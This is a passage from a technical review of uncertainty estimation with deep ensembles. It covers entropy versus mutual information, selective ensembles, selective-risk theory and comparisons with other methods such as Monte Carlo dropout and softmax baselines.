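Malinin and Gales compared three scores on CIFAR-10, using Monte Carlo dropout rather than separately trained networks. The error-detection AUROC was 0.925 for the maximum averaged probability, 0.920 for total entropy and 0.904 for mutual information. These AUROCs are directly comparable because the scores came from the same classifier. The gap was wider on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.484, 0.455 and 0.376, in the same order), which is more sensitive to false alarms when errors are rare. Malinin and Gales point out that the maximum probability is the probability of the predicted class, while the other two scores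 depend on the whole distribution.

*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) reports larger differences for ensembles of gradient-boosted decision trees. It measures them by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ordering of the errors and 100 for a perfect one. On the Adult dataset of census records, total entropy scored 72 and mutual information 49. On Click, they scored 43 and 22. Total entropy scored higher on all eight classification datasets.

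But total uncertainty from these ensembles was no better at finding errors than total uncertainty from a single boosted model. The researchers say this is because a boosted model already adds up many trees and because the members' disagreement was too small to change the total much. Neither reason necessarily applies to neural networks, so the comparison between total uncertainty and disagreement is more relevant to deep ensembles than the lack of benefit from ensembling.

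*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) covers ensembles of separately trained networks, with ten members for translation and six for speech recognition. These models produce a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there are several ways to score the whole output. One is to average the log-probabilities of its tokens. Another is to average the entropy or mutual information at each position, which also takes into account the tokens the system could have chosen but did not. The table gives prediction rejection ratios, which measure how well each score ranks sentences by output quality.

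| Test set | Log-probability of the output | Average token entropy | Average token mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean speech | 65.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| LibriSpeech, other speech | 71.7 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| AMI speech | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 25.9 | 29.8 |

The output's log-probability, which the researchers count as a measure of total uncertainty, was the best score on every test set, ahead of all the disagreement measures they tried. But total entropy was only slightly ahead of mutual information on four of the sets and behind it on English to French. Much of log-probability's advantage in translation therefore seems to come from scoring the sentence the system produced, rather than from including data uncertainty. The researchers suggest that entropy does poorly here because a sentence has many acceptable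 translations, so the probabilities of words the system didn't use add irrelevant information.

Entropy and mutual information also ignore any order among the classes. If the classes are grades of a disease, confusing grade 1 with grade 4 is usually worse than confusing it with grade 2. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tests measures that take order into account, again with boosted trees. A measure based on variance gave the best compromise between getting the class exactly right and keeping mistakes small.

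### Disagreement is often better at finding unfamiliar inputs

In out-of-distribution detection, however, a familiar but ambiguous input can be mistaken for an unfamiliar one because its total entropy is high. Mutual information subtracts the ambiguity that the members agree on.

One test on synthetic data in the boosted-tree paper used ten models trained on a grid of 81 cells, excluding the cells inside a heart-shaped region. The target was noisier in some cells than in others. Total uncertainty matched the noise in the cells with training data but took arbitrary values inside the heart. Knowledge uncertainty separated the heart from the other cells perfectly.

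Results on real data are more mixed. The figures below are AUROCs for telling familiar test inputs from unfamiliar ones. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, SVHN house numbers, and OMNIGLOT handwritten characters.

| Ensemble | Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.906 | 0.837 |
| Dropout | MNIST with added noise | OMNIGLOT | 0.584 | 0.791 |
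| 100 networks | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 100 networks | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.824 | 0.884 |
| 100 networks | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| 10 boosted models | Adult | Unrelated dataset | 0.52 | 0.89 |

The noisy MNIST result fits the theory well. Without noise, total entropy and mutual information both scored close to 0.99. Malinin and Gales then added heavy noise to the training and test images, which made the digits hard to read. Total entropy rose on familiar digits too and became almost useless for spotting unfamiliar characters, while mutual information remained somewhat useful.

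Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, who reported the results for the ensembles of 100 networks, attribute the ties to the low ambiguity of the image datasets, which leaves little data uncertainty for mutual information to subtract. They expect a larger benefit on tasks with more data uncertainty. This explanation is plausible given the MNIST result, but it doesn't explain why mutual information did worse than entropy for dropout on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales also found that dropout did not always beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they took as support for their view that it is hard to make an ensemble's members disagree on the right inputs.

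The gap on Adult probably overstates the benefit in practice. The researchers had no natural unfamiliar examples, so they made artificial ones by taking numerical values from an unrelated dataset and picking categories at random. These may be easier to recognise than the unusual records a deployed system would meet. Even with such examples, mutual information was not always better. On the Amazon dataset, it scored 0.88 against 0.86 with one way of building the ensemble, but 0.74 against 0.86 with another.

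### Can the two parts be separated?

One mathematical difficulty is that mutual information cannot exceed $\log K$ minus the members' average entropy, because total entropy over $K$ classes cannot exceed $\log K$. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.60 nats, mutual information is at most 0.093 nats. If every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes for an unfamiliar input, the formula counts nearly all of the uncertainty as data uncertainty, even though it comes from a lack of knowledge.

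The formula can also make the opposite mistake and count noise in the data as knowledge uncertainty. This would happen if the input with three probabilities of 0.99 and two of 0.01 were really a coin toss, and each network had become overconfident in one direction because of its random starting weights. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* reports something similar in a second synthetic test, in which three classes formed interlocking spirals. Knowledge uncertainty was high outside the training region, as intended, but it also showed traces of the boundaries between the classes. The paper attributes these traces to each model putting the boundary in a slightly different place.

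Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement rises on shifted data independently of the members' own uncertainty. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on newly collected or artificially corrupted images of the same classes. Variance among the members was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found, but so was the members' average uncertainty. At the same average uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and many were not statistically significant.

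In that comparison, the members' disagreement added almost no information about whether an image was shifted beyond what their average uncertainty already gave. If knowledge uncertainty were a separate signal, it should have been higher on the shifted images. The finding is part of a wider argument about whether diversity explains the benefits of ensembles.

The LSUN result does not contradict the CIFAR-100 result above, because the unfamiliar inputs were different. Abe and colleagues used new versions of known classes, while the LSUN scenes came from outside the classes the networks had learned. Disagreement may carry extra information about one kind of unfamiliar input but not the other. Either way, high mutual information is evidence that the members disagree, but concluding that more training data would make them agree requires a further assumption.

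### Abstaining when the vote is not significant

A bank might want to avoid refusing someone a loan because of the random seed it used in training. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use vote disagreement for this purpose. Their ensemble works as follows:

1. Train $n$ networks with independent random choices, such as different starting weights.
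2. Count the members' votes on an input, and take the numbers for the two most popular classes, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Run a two-sided binomial test. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as $n_A$ to $n_B$ if each vote were equally likely to go to either class.
4. Answer with the most popular class if that probability is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, and abstain otherwise.

The abstention rate depends heavily on the number of members. Even a unanimous vote of five has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, so an ensemble of five always abstains when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The table shows the narrowest vote that passes the test for each ensemble size, with the abstention rates that Black and colleagues measured on three of their seven datasets.

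| Members | Narrowest passing vote | German Credit | Adult | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 29.1% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 20.5% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The modal prediction is the class that the training procedure would produce most often if repeated many times. The method guarantees that, for any input, a selective ensemble predicts a different class with probability at most $\alpha$. If the average abstention rate is at most $\beta$, two such ensembles give different outputs on at most $2(\alpha + \beta)$ of inputs on average, counting an abstention by just one of them as a difference.

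In the experiments, consistency was much better than these bounds require. Black and colleagues drew 24 single networks for each of the tabular datasets and compared every pair. At least one pair disagreed on 57% of the test cases in German Credit, and on between 4% and 10% in the other datasets, including two image datasets. With selective ensembles of ten or more networks, they found no conflicting answers on any dataset.

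None of this guarantees correct answers, because the modal prediction can be wrong. On a dataset of recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, selective ensembles of ten abstained on 5.0% of all cases and answered 66.0% of all cases correctly. They were wrong on about 30% of the cases they answered, even though their answers were consistent. An ordinary ensemble of ten that answered every case was wrong on 31.2%, so abstaining barely reduced the error rate.

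The benefit was larger on German Credit and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. On German Credit, accuracy was about 81% on the answered cases, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary ensemble on all cases. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 94% and 92%. Inputs with divided votes were evidently misclassified more often than average on these datasets. But these figures do not show whether rejecting inputs by averaged confidence would have removed more errors at the same coverage. Black and colleagues treat consistency and avoiding uncertain predictions as different goals.

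### Disagreement in regression

In regression, the ensemble's variance likewise splits into the members' average variance, which represents data uncertainty, and the variance of their means, which represents knowledge uncertainty. The boosted-tree experiments gave similar results to those in classification. On a dataset of concrete strength, total variance had a prediction rejection ratio of 44, compared with 27 for the variance of the means. The variance of the means was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.79 for total variance.

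In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) compared disagreement with two other ways of deciding when to abstain. Their models predict a value and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The simplest selector rejects the inputs with the widest intervals. The disagreement selector uses five separately trained models and rejects the inputs on which their predicted values, or the bounds of their intervals, vary most. Rubi and Katz's method adds a learned gate, an extra output trained jointly with the predictor to decide which inputs to accept.

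They compare the selectors by their selection efficiency,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{width}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{selector}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{width}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}},$$

where the oracle ranks inputs by their actual error. An efficiency of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches rejection by interval width, and a negative value is worse than rejection by width. The AURC here covers coverages from 30% to 100%. Rubi and Katz calculate it once with the root mean squared error of the predicted values and once with an interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. The table gives medians over 18 tabular datasets.

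| Selector | Efficiency, squared error | Efficiency, interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement on predicted values | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Disagreement on interval bounds | −0.37 | −0.55 |

On squared error, each form of disagreement did worse than interval width on 18 of 20 datasets, including two image datasets in the total. On the interval score, the two forms did worse on 13 and 14 of the 19 datasets for which Rubi and Katz could calculate an efficiency. The learned gate had a higher efficiency than either form of disagreement on every dataset.

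The comparison with width is the more direct of the two, because both scores rank the predictions of the same ensemble. The gate and the ensemble make different predictions, so a higher efficiency for the gate means that it captures more of the improvement available to its own predictor, not necessarily that its final error is lower. The gate needs one network pass per input and the ensemble needs five, but Rubi and Katz train a new model for every coverage level. They estimate that training the models for a ten-level curve takes about 16 times as long as training a single interval model.

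Compared with interval width, disagreement did worst on datasets where the amount of noise varied most between inputs, with a rank correlation of −0.87 for predicted values. This makes sense if disagreement ignores noise. But Rubi and Katz measure the variation in noise by how closely interval width tracks the size of the error, so width is, almost by definition, hard to beat on datasets where this measure is high.

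The ensemble's disagreement was still informative about less typical inputs. For each dataset, Rubi and Katz examined the fifth of cases with the highest values of the input variable most closely related to the error. With the thresholds set for 70% coverage overall, the abstention rate in this group rose by a median of 4.6 percentage points for interval width and 13.1 for disagreement on predicted values. It rose by 19.3 points for the learned gate. Rubi and Katz used the errors to choose these groups, so this is weaker evidence than a test on data from a new source.

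## Why averaging removes confident mistakes

The simplest argument for averaging predictions comes from convexity. By Jensen's inequality, if a loss function is convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' losses. This applies to cross-entropy. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class. Their losses are $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ and $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$, which average 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The better member alone would have a lower loss, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

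Mattei and Garreau (2023) show in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that with a convex loss, adding a member never raises the expected loss. The proof treats an average of $M$ predictions as the average of $M$ smaller ensembles, each with one member left out, and then applies Jensen's inequality. It requires the order of the members to carry no information, which is true of networks that differ only in their random seeds. The result can fail when order matters. For example, if the third member is a copy of the first, the three are on average no better than the first two alone, and usually worse.

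### Errors are not a convex loss

Selective risk counts each answer as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. This loss is not convex, so averaging can either create or correct an error. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and A is correct. If three members give A probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43 and the ensemble answers B. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90, two members are wrong, but the average is 0.57 and the ensemble answers A.

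Mattei and Garreau prove that, under some technical conditions, adding members to an ensemble eventually makes errors rarer on inputs that an infinitely large ensemble would get right, and more common on inputs it would get wrong. They illustrate this with Monte Carlo dropout on a network that tells melanomas from benign growths in skin images. As they added passes, accuracy on the whole test set showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that the infinite average would get right and fell on the others, while cross-entropy fell on both groups.

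Selective risk also depends on the order of the confidence scores, so to reduce it, averaging has to lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

One way to get a proof is to assume that the members' errors are independent, but *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic. If the errors of the five ImageNet networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong at most 7.6% of the time, whereas the measured error of their averaged predictions was 19.1%.

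### Definite and ambiguous inputs

Ding and colleagues prove a result about selective risk without assuming independence. It has three premises:

1. Every input is either definite or ambiguous. On a definite input, all members give exactly the same probabilities. On an ambiguous input, their probabilities may be correlated, but their joint probability density must be bounded.
2. When a single member is nearly certain, it is wrong more often on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones.
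3. A single member is sometimes nearly certain on both kinds of input. Formally, the density of its confidence stays above zero as confidence approaches 1.

The condition on the density rules out members that always give the same probability as each other on ambiguous inputs. The pairs of values from two such members would all lie on a line, where the density would be infinite.

The central lemma limits how often the ensemble can be nearly certain on an ambiguous input:

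$$P\left(c_{\text{avg}}(x) \ge t \mid \text{ambiguous}\right) \le B\,M^{M-1}(1-t)^M.$$

$B$ is the sum over classes of the highest value of the joint density of the members' probabilities for each class. The exponent is $M$ because an average can be close to 1 only if every member's probability is. For five members to average at least 0.98 for a class, their probabilities can fall short of 1 by at most 0.10 in total, so each must be at least 0.90. In general, each member's probability must fall in a range whose width is proportional to $1-t$. Because the joint density is bounded, the chance that all $M$ do so is at most proportional to $(1-t)^M$.

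The chance that a single network's confidence on an ambiguous input exceeds a high threshold $t$ shrinks only in proportion to $1-t$, so raising $t$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts it about tenfold. For an ensemble of five networks, the same change cuts the upper bound on that chance by a factor of 100,000.

Averaging leaves the scores of definite inputs unchanged, because all the members give the same probabilities. Ding and colleagues use this to bound the ensemble's selective risk:

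$$R_{\text{ens}}(t) \le R_{\text{def}}(t) + \frac{\gamma(1-t)^M}{\gamma(1-t)^M + P(\text{definite and } c \ge t)}.$$

$R_{\text{def}}$ is a single member's selective risk on definite inputs, $c$ is that member's confidence, and $\gamma$ is $B\,M^{M-1}$ times the share of ambiguous inputs. The fraction is an upper limit on the share of the ensemble's accepted inputs that are ambiguous, and the bound treats all of them as errors.

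As $t$ approaches 1, the fraction goes to zero because, by the third premise, the chance of accepting a definite input shrinks no faster than $1-t$. For a single network, ambiguous inputs remain a fixed share of the most confident predictions, so by the second premise its selective risk stays higher. By the theorem, there is some coverage $\phi_0$ below which the ensemble always has a lower selective risk than any of its members at the same coverage.

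### A numerical example

In a hypothetical two-class problem, 800 of 1,000 inputs are definite and 200 are ambiguous. On the definite inputs, the networks have a 1% error rate and their confidence is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. On the ambiguous inputs, each network's probability for class A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other networks. The single networks and the ensemble are both wrong on 40% of the ambiguous inputs at every confidence level, so averaging changes the confidence scores but does not reduce the total number of errors.

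With a threshold of 0.95, one network accepts half the definite inputs (400) and a tenth of the ambiguous ones (20), for a coverage of 42%. Of these, it gets 4 definite and 8 ambiguous inputs wrong, so its selective risk is 12/420, or 2.9%.

The average of two networks reaches the same coverage with a threshold of $t = 0.948$. The chance that it accepts an ambiguous input is $4(1-t)^2$, or 1.1%, so it accepts about 418 definite inputs and 2 ambiguous ones. It makes about 5 errors, for a selective risk of 1.2%.

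| Coverage | One network | Average of two | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 42% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The benefit disappears at 84% coverage. By then all three systems have accepted every definite input, and their answers on the ambiguous inputs they add are wrong 40% of the time, whatever the order. An ensemble can still do better at high coverage if it also gets more answers right, but the theorem does not cover that case.

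Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but networks trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual benefit is usually smaller. The theorem also holds for correlated members.

### Averaging on only half the inputs

Real inputs do not divide neatly into two kinds. Ding and colleagues based the first premise on an experiment with five-member ensembles on three image datasets and three text datasets. They measured each test input's ambiguity by

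$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert p^{(m)} - \bar p\right\rVert^2},$$

which is nearly the square root of the variance score $d_{\text{var}}$. They then split each test set at its median ambiguity and built two hybrid systems. One averaged the members on the more ambiguous half and used a single member on the rest. The other did the reverse.

On every dataset, the first hybrid's risk-coverage curve almost matched the full ensemble's, and the second hybrid's almost matched the single network's. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the more ambiguous half.

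The second result is unsurprising, since averaging members that already agree can hardly change anything. The first is more useful because it shows that the small differences on the other half can be ignored, which supports treating those inputs as definite. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the joint density on ambiguous inputs is bounded.

### How well the other premises hold up

To test the second and third premises, Ding and colleagues counted an input as definite if its ambiguity was below 0.001 for images or 0.01 for text. They looked at a single member's predictions above confidence thresholds from 0.990 to 0.998 for images and from 0.90 to 0.98 for text. On all six datasets, the error rate was higher on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones. Single members also had confidence close to 1 on some inputs of both kinds. Both results held for other architectures, a subset of ImageNet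 and an ensemble of 20.

When they also tested the lemma, averaging removed nearly all the ambiguous inputs from the highest confidence range and had little effect on the definite ones. This follows partly from how they sorted the inputs. An input counts as ambiguous only if the members differ on it, and members cannot differ much when they all give the same class a probability of almost 100%.

The theorem does not give the size of $\phi_0$. Ding and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from the test data. The bound depends on $B$, which they considered too hard to measure because it involves a density with as many dimensions as the ensemble has members, so they tried a range of values for $B$. The table shows the coverage up to which a five-member ensemble is guaranteed to do better.

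| Assumed $B$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 73.7% | 32.0% | 56.5% |
| $10^5$ | 73.5% | 31.8% | 38.7% |
| $10^8$ | 59.9% | 26.9% | 0% |
| $10^9$ | 0% | 18.0% | 0% |

It is hard to know which row is realistic. $B$ must be at least the number of classes, and with many classes it could be far larger, because members give most classes a probability near zero and the density there can be very high. But the proof uses the density only where the members' probabilities are close to 1, so a smaller constant might be enough.

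The ensemble helped over a wider range than the guarantee covers. On five of the six datasets, it had a lower selective risk than a single network at every coverage. The exception was MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, where the single network did better at coverages of about 30% and 90%. MRPC has only about 400 test examples, so at 30% coverage one extra error raises the selective risk by almost a percentage point.

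Ding and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends to high coverage because most inputs are definite and have a confidence very close to 1. After averaging, these inputs rank above nearly all the ambiguous ones, so the ensemble can accept most of them before it has to accept many ambiguous inputs, as in the numerical example. This pattern held throughout their experiments, but the theorem does not assume it.

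### Why separately trained networks differ

The theorem assumes that members give different probabilities on ambiguous inputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, explain why networks with the same architecture and training data learn different things. The loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the network's weights, has many regions of low loss, and the random starting weights affect which one a network reaches.

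Two networks can have different weights but make the same predictions, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Fort and colleagues therefore compared the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-10, versions of a network saved at different points in one training run gave similar predictions. Networks trained from different random starts gave predictions that differed much more, although their accuracy was about the same.

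The researchers also varied a trained network's weights in four ways, including dropout and random noise fitted to the last stages of training. The resulting networks made predictions close to the original's, even when their weights were far from the original's. In another test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, and the researchers measured how much their predictions differed with a summed version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It was 0.384 for networks trained from separate starts, 0.153 for networks from one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three of the four ways of varying a trained network.

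Inaccurate networks disagree easily, because they can be wrong in many ways. Fort and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the rate of disagreement by the error rate. At similar accuracy, networks trained from separate starts still gave more varied predictions than any of the four methods, and the gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for using this ratio. For ensembles that meet a condition called competence, if members disagree much less often than they are wrong, combining them can improve accuracy only slightly.

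Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Each change made predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The order of the examples mattered more at higher learning rates.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) connects these differences to errors. It compares ensembles whose members came from the same low-loss region, or basin, with ensembles of networks trained from different starting points. Each network was trained on half of CIFAR-10.

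| Measure (ResNet) | Same basin | Different starts |
|---|---|---|
| Two members give the same wrong answer | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Two members give different wrong answers | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Accuracy after averaging | 72.2% | 78.2% |

A second convolutional architecture, VGG, gave similar results. The difference was smaller in a simple fully connected network, where members gave the same wrong answer on 24.5% of images against 18.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the same-basin members were made by blending the weights of two networks trained on different halves of the data.

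### Why the differences are useful

Different basins do not guarantee better predictions, although *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the ability to reach them as the common explanation for the success of deep ensembles. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained networks on random Gaussian noise labeled by another network. Averaging did not help, even though the members had different random starts. In one case, a single network was 67.7% accurate and the ensemble 65.1%.

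One explanation is that real data often has several features that are each enough to identify a class. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows. If it learns one of these and can classify most of the training images with it, further training does little to teach it the others.

In their simplest example, each of two classes has two such features. In each class, 80% of the inputs contain both features, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Early in training, a network learns one feature per class, and its random start determines which one. It then classifies 90% of the training inputs correctly and uses irrelevant details to memorise the rest. Its accuracy is 100% on the training data but only 90% on new data, because it fails on inputs that lack the feature it learned.

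Another network may have learned the other feature, in which case it classifies those inputs correctly. Averaging the networks' outputs lets its strong evidence for the correct class outweigh the first network's weak evidence for the wrong one. With five networks, the chance that all of them learn the same feature for a given class is 1 in 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks with many classes, and they give some evidence that it applies to real networks. They trained new networks on the intermediate outputs of a trained CIFAR-100 image classifier, first with all the channels and then with only an eighth of them. Single-network accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. The members with incomplete information had evidently learned complementary things.

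A second test started from an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-100. Averaging had raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%. The researchers then trained ten new networks to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities instead of the original labels. The new networks were individually more accurate, at 73.6% on average, but averaging their predictions raised accuracy only to 75.6%. The theory predicts this smaller gain if each new network has already learned most of the features that were spread across the original ensemble.

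These results support the idea that separate networks fail on different inputs for systematic reasons. They measure accuracy rather than error ranking, so they do not directly show that averaging lowers confidence on the remaining mistakes.

### Members that agree and are wrong

Averaging does not help with an input on which all the members confidently give the same wrong answer. In the bound on selective risk, such mistakes on definite inputs belong to $R_{\text{def}}$, which is the same for the ensemble as for a single member. In the numerical example, they account for the 1% error rate that remains however many networks are averaged.

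Separately trained members still make many of the same errors. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves that if the members' vote shares are calibrated in a certain sense, the average rate at which two members disagree equals the average error rate of a single member. With two classes, members disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If each has an error rate of 10%, both must therefore be wrong on 5% of inputs, which is half of each member's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. Language models built from the same base model with different seeds also share errors, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two such models used as judges.

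Suppose that, in the numerical example, the networks give identical probabilities on half the ambiguous inputs and independent ones on the other half. At 42% coverage, the selective risk is then 2.05% for two networks and 1.95% for five, compared with 1.2% and 1.0% when the probabilities are independent on all the ambiguous inputs. Adding more networks would barely reduce the risk further, because averaging doesn't lower the high scores of mistakes that all the networks share.

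Real ensembles have a similar floor. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' five-member ensemble had an error rate of 5.31% when it answered every input. The rate fell to 0.17% at 70% coverage and 0.11% at 60%, but it was still 0.10% at 10%. On SVHN, the house-number photographs, the error rate fell from 2.44% to 0.59% at 90% coverage, then more slowly to 0.21% at 10%.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers to mislabelled images. Ding and colleagues inspected the hardest 0.1% of the SVHN training images and found that all 73 had wrong labels, compared with 1 of 50 for CIFAR-10. They then removed the mislabelled images from the hardest 1% of the SVHN training and test sets. A five-member ensemble retrained on the cleaned data had an AURC of 0.0006, down from 0.0037.

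## How ensembles rank against other uncertainty methods

A deep ensemble takes several times as much compute as one network, so it needs to outperform uncertainty methods that take less. Ensembles have often ranked first or close to it on AURC and selective risk, which score the whole system, though one large benchmark found few significant differences between methods. They have no consistent lead over the maximum softmax probability of a single network when researchers score only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both findings can hold because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors, which improves its AURC and selective risk.

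### Confidence on distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight instead of one value. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone. They left out methods designed for selective prediction or out-of-distribution detection because these rely on different assumptions and are hard to compare fairly with the others.

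The main image tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 16 types of image distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on the distorted images. Calibration error was similarly low across methods when the distortion was mild, but ensembles had the lowest error when the distortion was stronger. Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on clean images, worked well on mild distortions but did worse on stronger ones. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members, although results kept improving up to 50.

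Calibration does not affect the order of the scores, but it matters for a system whose threshold is fixed in advance. Suppose a system accepts predictions with a confidence above 0.90, which gives it 80% coverage and a 2% error rate on clean images. The classifier is less accurate on blurred images. If its confidence also falls, fewer predictions pass the threshold. If its confidence stays high, coverage remains near 80% and the error rate among accepted predictions rises. AURC would not show this problem, because it compares systems at equal coverage.

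Ovadia and colleagues also plotted accuracy above each confidence threshold, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had. For one strength of blur, they added the number of images above each threshold. Ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods at high confidence. But the ensembles were also more accurate overall on distorted images, which would raise their curves even if their confidence scores were no better at separating correct predictions from errors.

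On rotated or displaced MNIST digits, all the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the normal test digits, but under strong shift it had by far the best Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). It was also the least likely to be confidently wrong. So ensembles, despite their advantage on larger image datasets, are not always the most cautious method.

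### Referring retinal scans to a doctor

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), by Band and colleagues, used a realistic medical decision as its test instead of artificial distortions. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, which doctors grade as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The classifier decides from a photograph of the retina whether the disease threatens the patient's sight, meaning a grade of moderate or worse.

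*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the scoring procedure for this kind of task. At a referral rate of $\gamma$, the system sends the fraction $\gamma$ of images it is most uncertain about to a doctor and is scored only on its predictions for the remaining $1-\gamma$. A referral rate of 20% therefore means a coverage of 80%. An unfamiliar image does little harm to the score if the system is uncertain enough about it to refer it at a low referral rate.

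In one of the benchmark's tests, the ordinary test set contains only eyes with no, mild or moderate retinopathy, while the shifted set contains only severe and proliferative cases. Every eye in the shifted set has sight-threatening disease, so every wrong answer is a missed case. A clinic can use the resulting curves to find the referral rate that gives the performance it wants, or to estimate the performance it will get from a fixed amount of expert time.

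These curves describe what a clinic would experience. Like AURC, however, they do not show whether one method beats another because it makes fewer errors or because it is better at choosing which patients to refer.

### A medical test that leaves out the accuracy gain

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, raised this objection about ensembles in particular. An ensemble usually classifies better than one of its members, so its risk-coverage curve can be lower even if both are equally good at detecting their own mistakes. They therefore used error-detection AUROC and the false positive rate at an 80% true positive rate.

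They tested nine confidence scores, including deep ensembles. The other eight were:

- the maximum softmax probability and DOCTOR, a score based on the sum of the squared class probabilities;
- Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which each average over variations of one network's weights;
- DUQ and TrustScore, which measure how close an input is to known classes in the network's internal representation;
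- ConfidNet, the add-on network described earlier.

None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the maximum softmax probability across the six datasets, which covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Better calibration or better out-of-distribution detection did not necessarily mean better detection of mistakes on familiar kinds of image.

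This is evidence against assuming that an ensemble will always rank its errors better than a single network, but an ensemble can still let through fewer errors if it is more accurate. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 90% and an ensemble has an accuracy of 92%, both with an AUROC of 0.85. The AUGRC, which is the average rate of undetected errors, is 0.0185 for the network and 0.0142 for the ensemble, a reduction of 23%. The ensemble would still have the lower AUGRC if its AUROC dropped to 0.80.

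Averaging can also lower an ensemble's AUROC by correcting the mistakes that were easiest to detect. Sample size is another concern with the ultrasound dataset, which has only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing.

### Dropout cannot stand in for separate networks

In the same year, Jaeger and colleagues published the other well-known study in which softmax was hard to beat. They did not test deep ensembles, and the closest method they tested was Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes through each network. They compared it with the ordinary softmax score on convolutional networks and on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives some of their AURC values, multiplied by 1,000.

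| Test images | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
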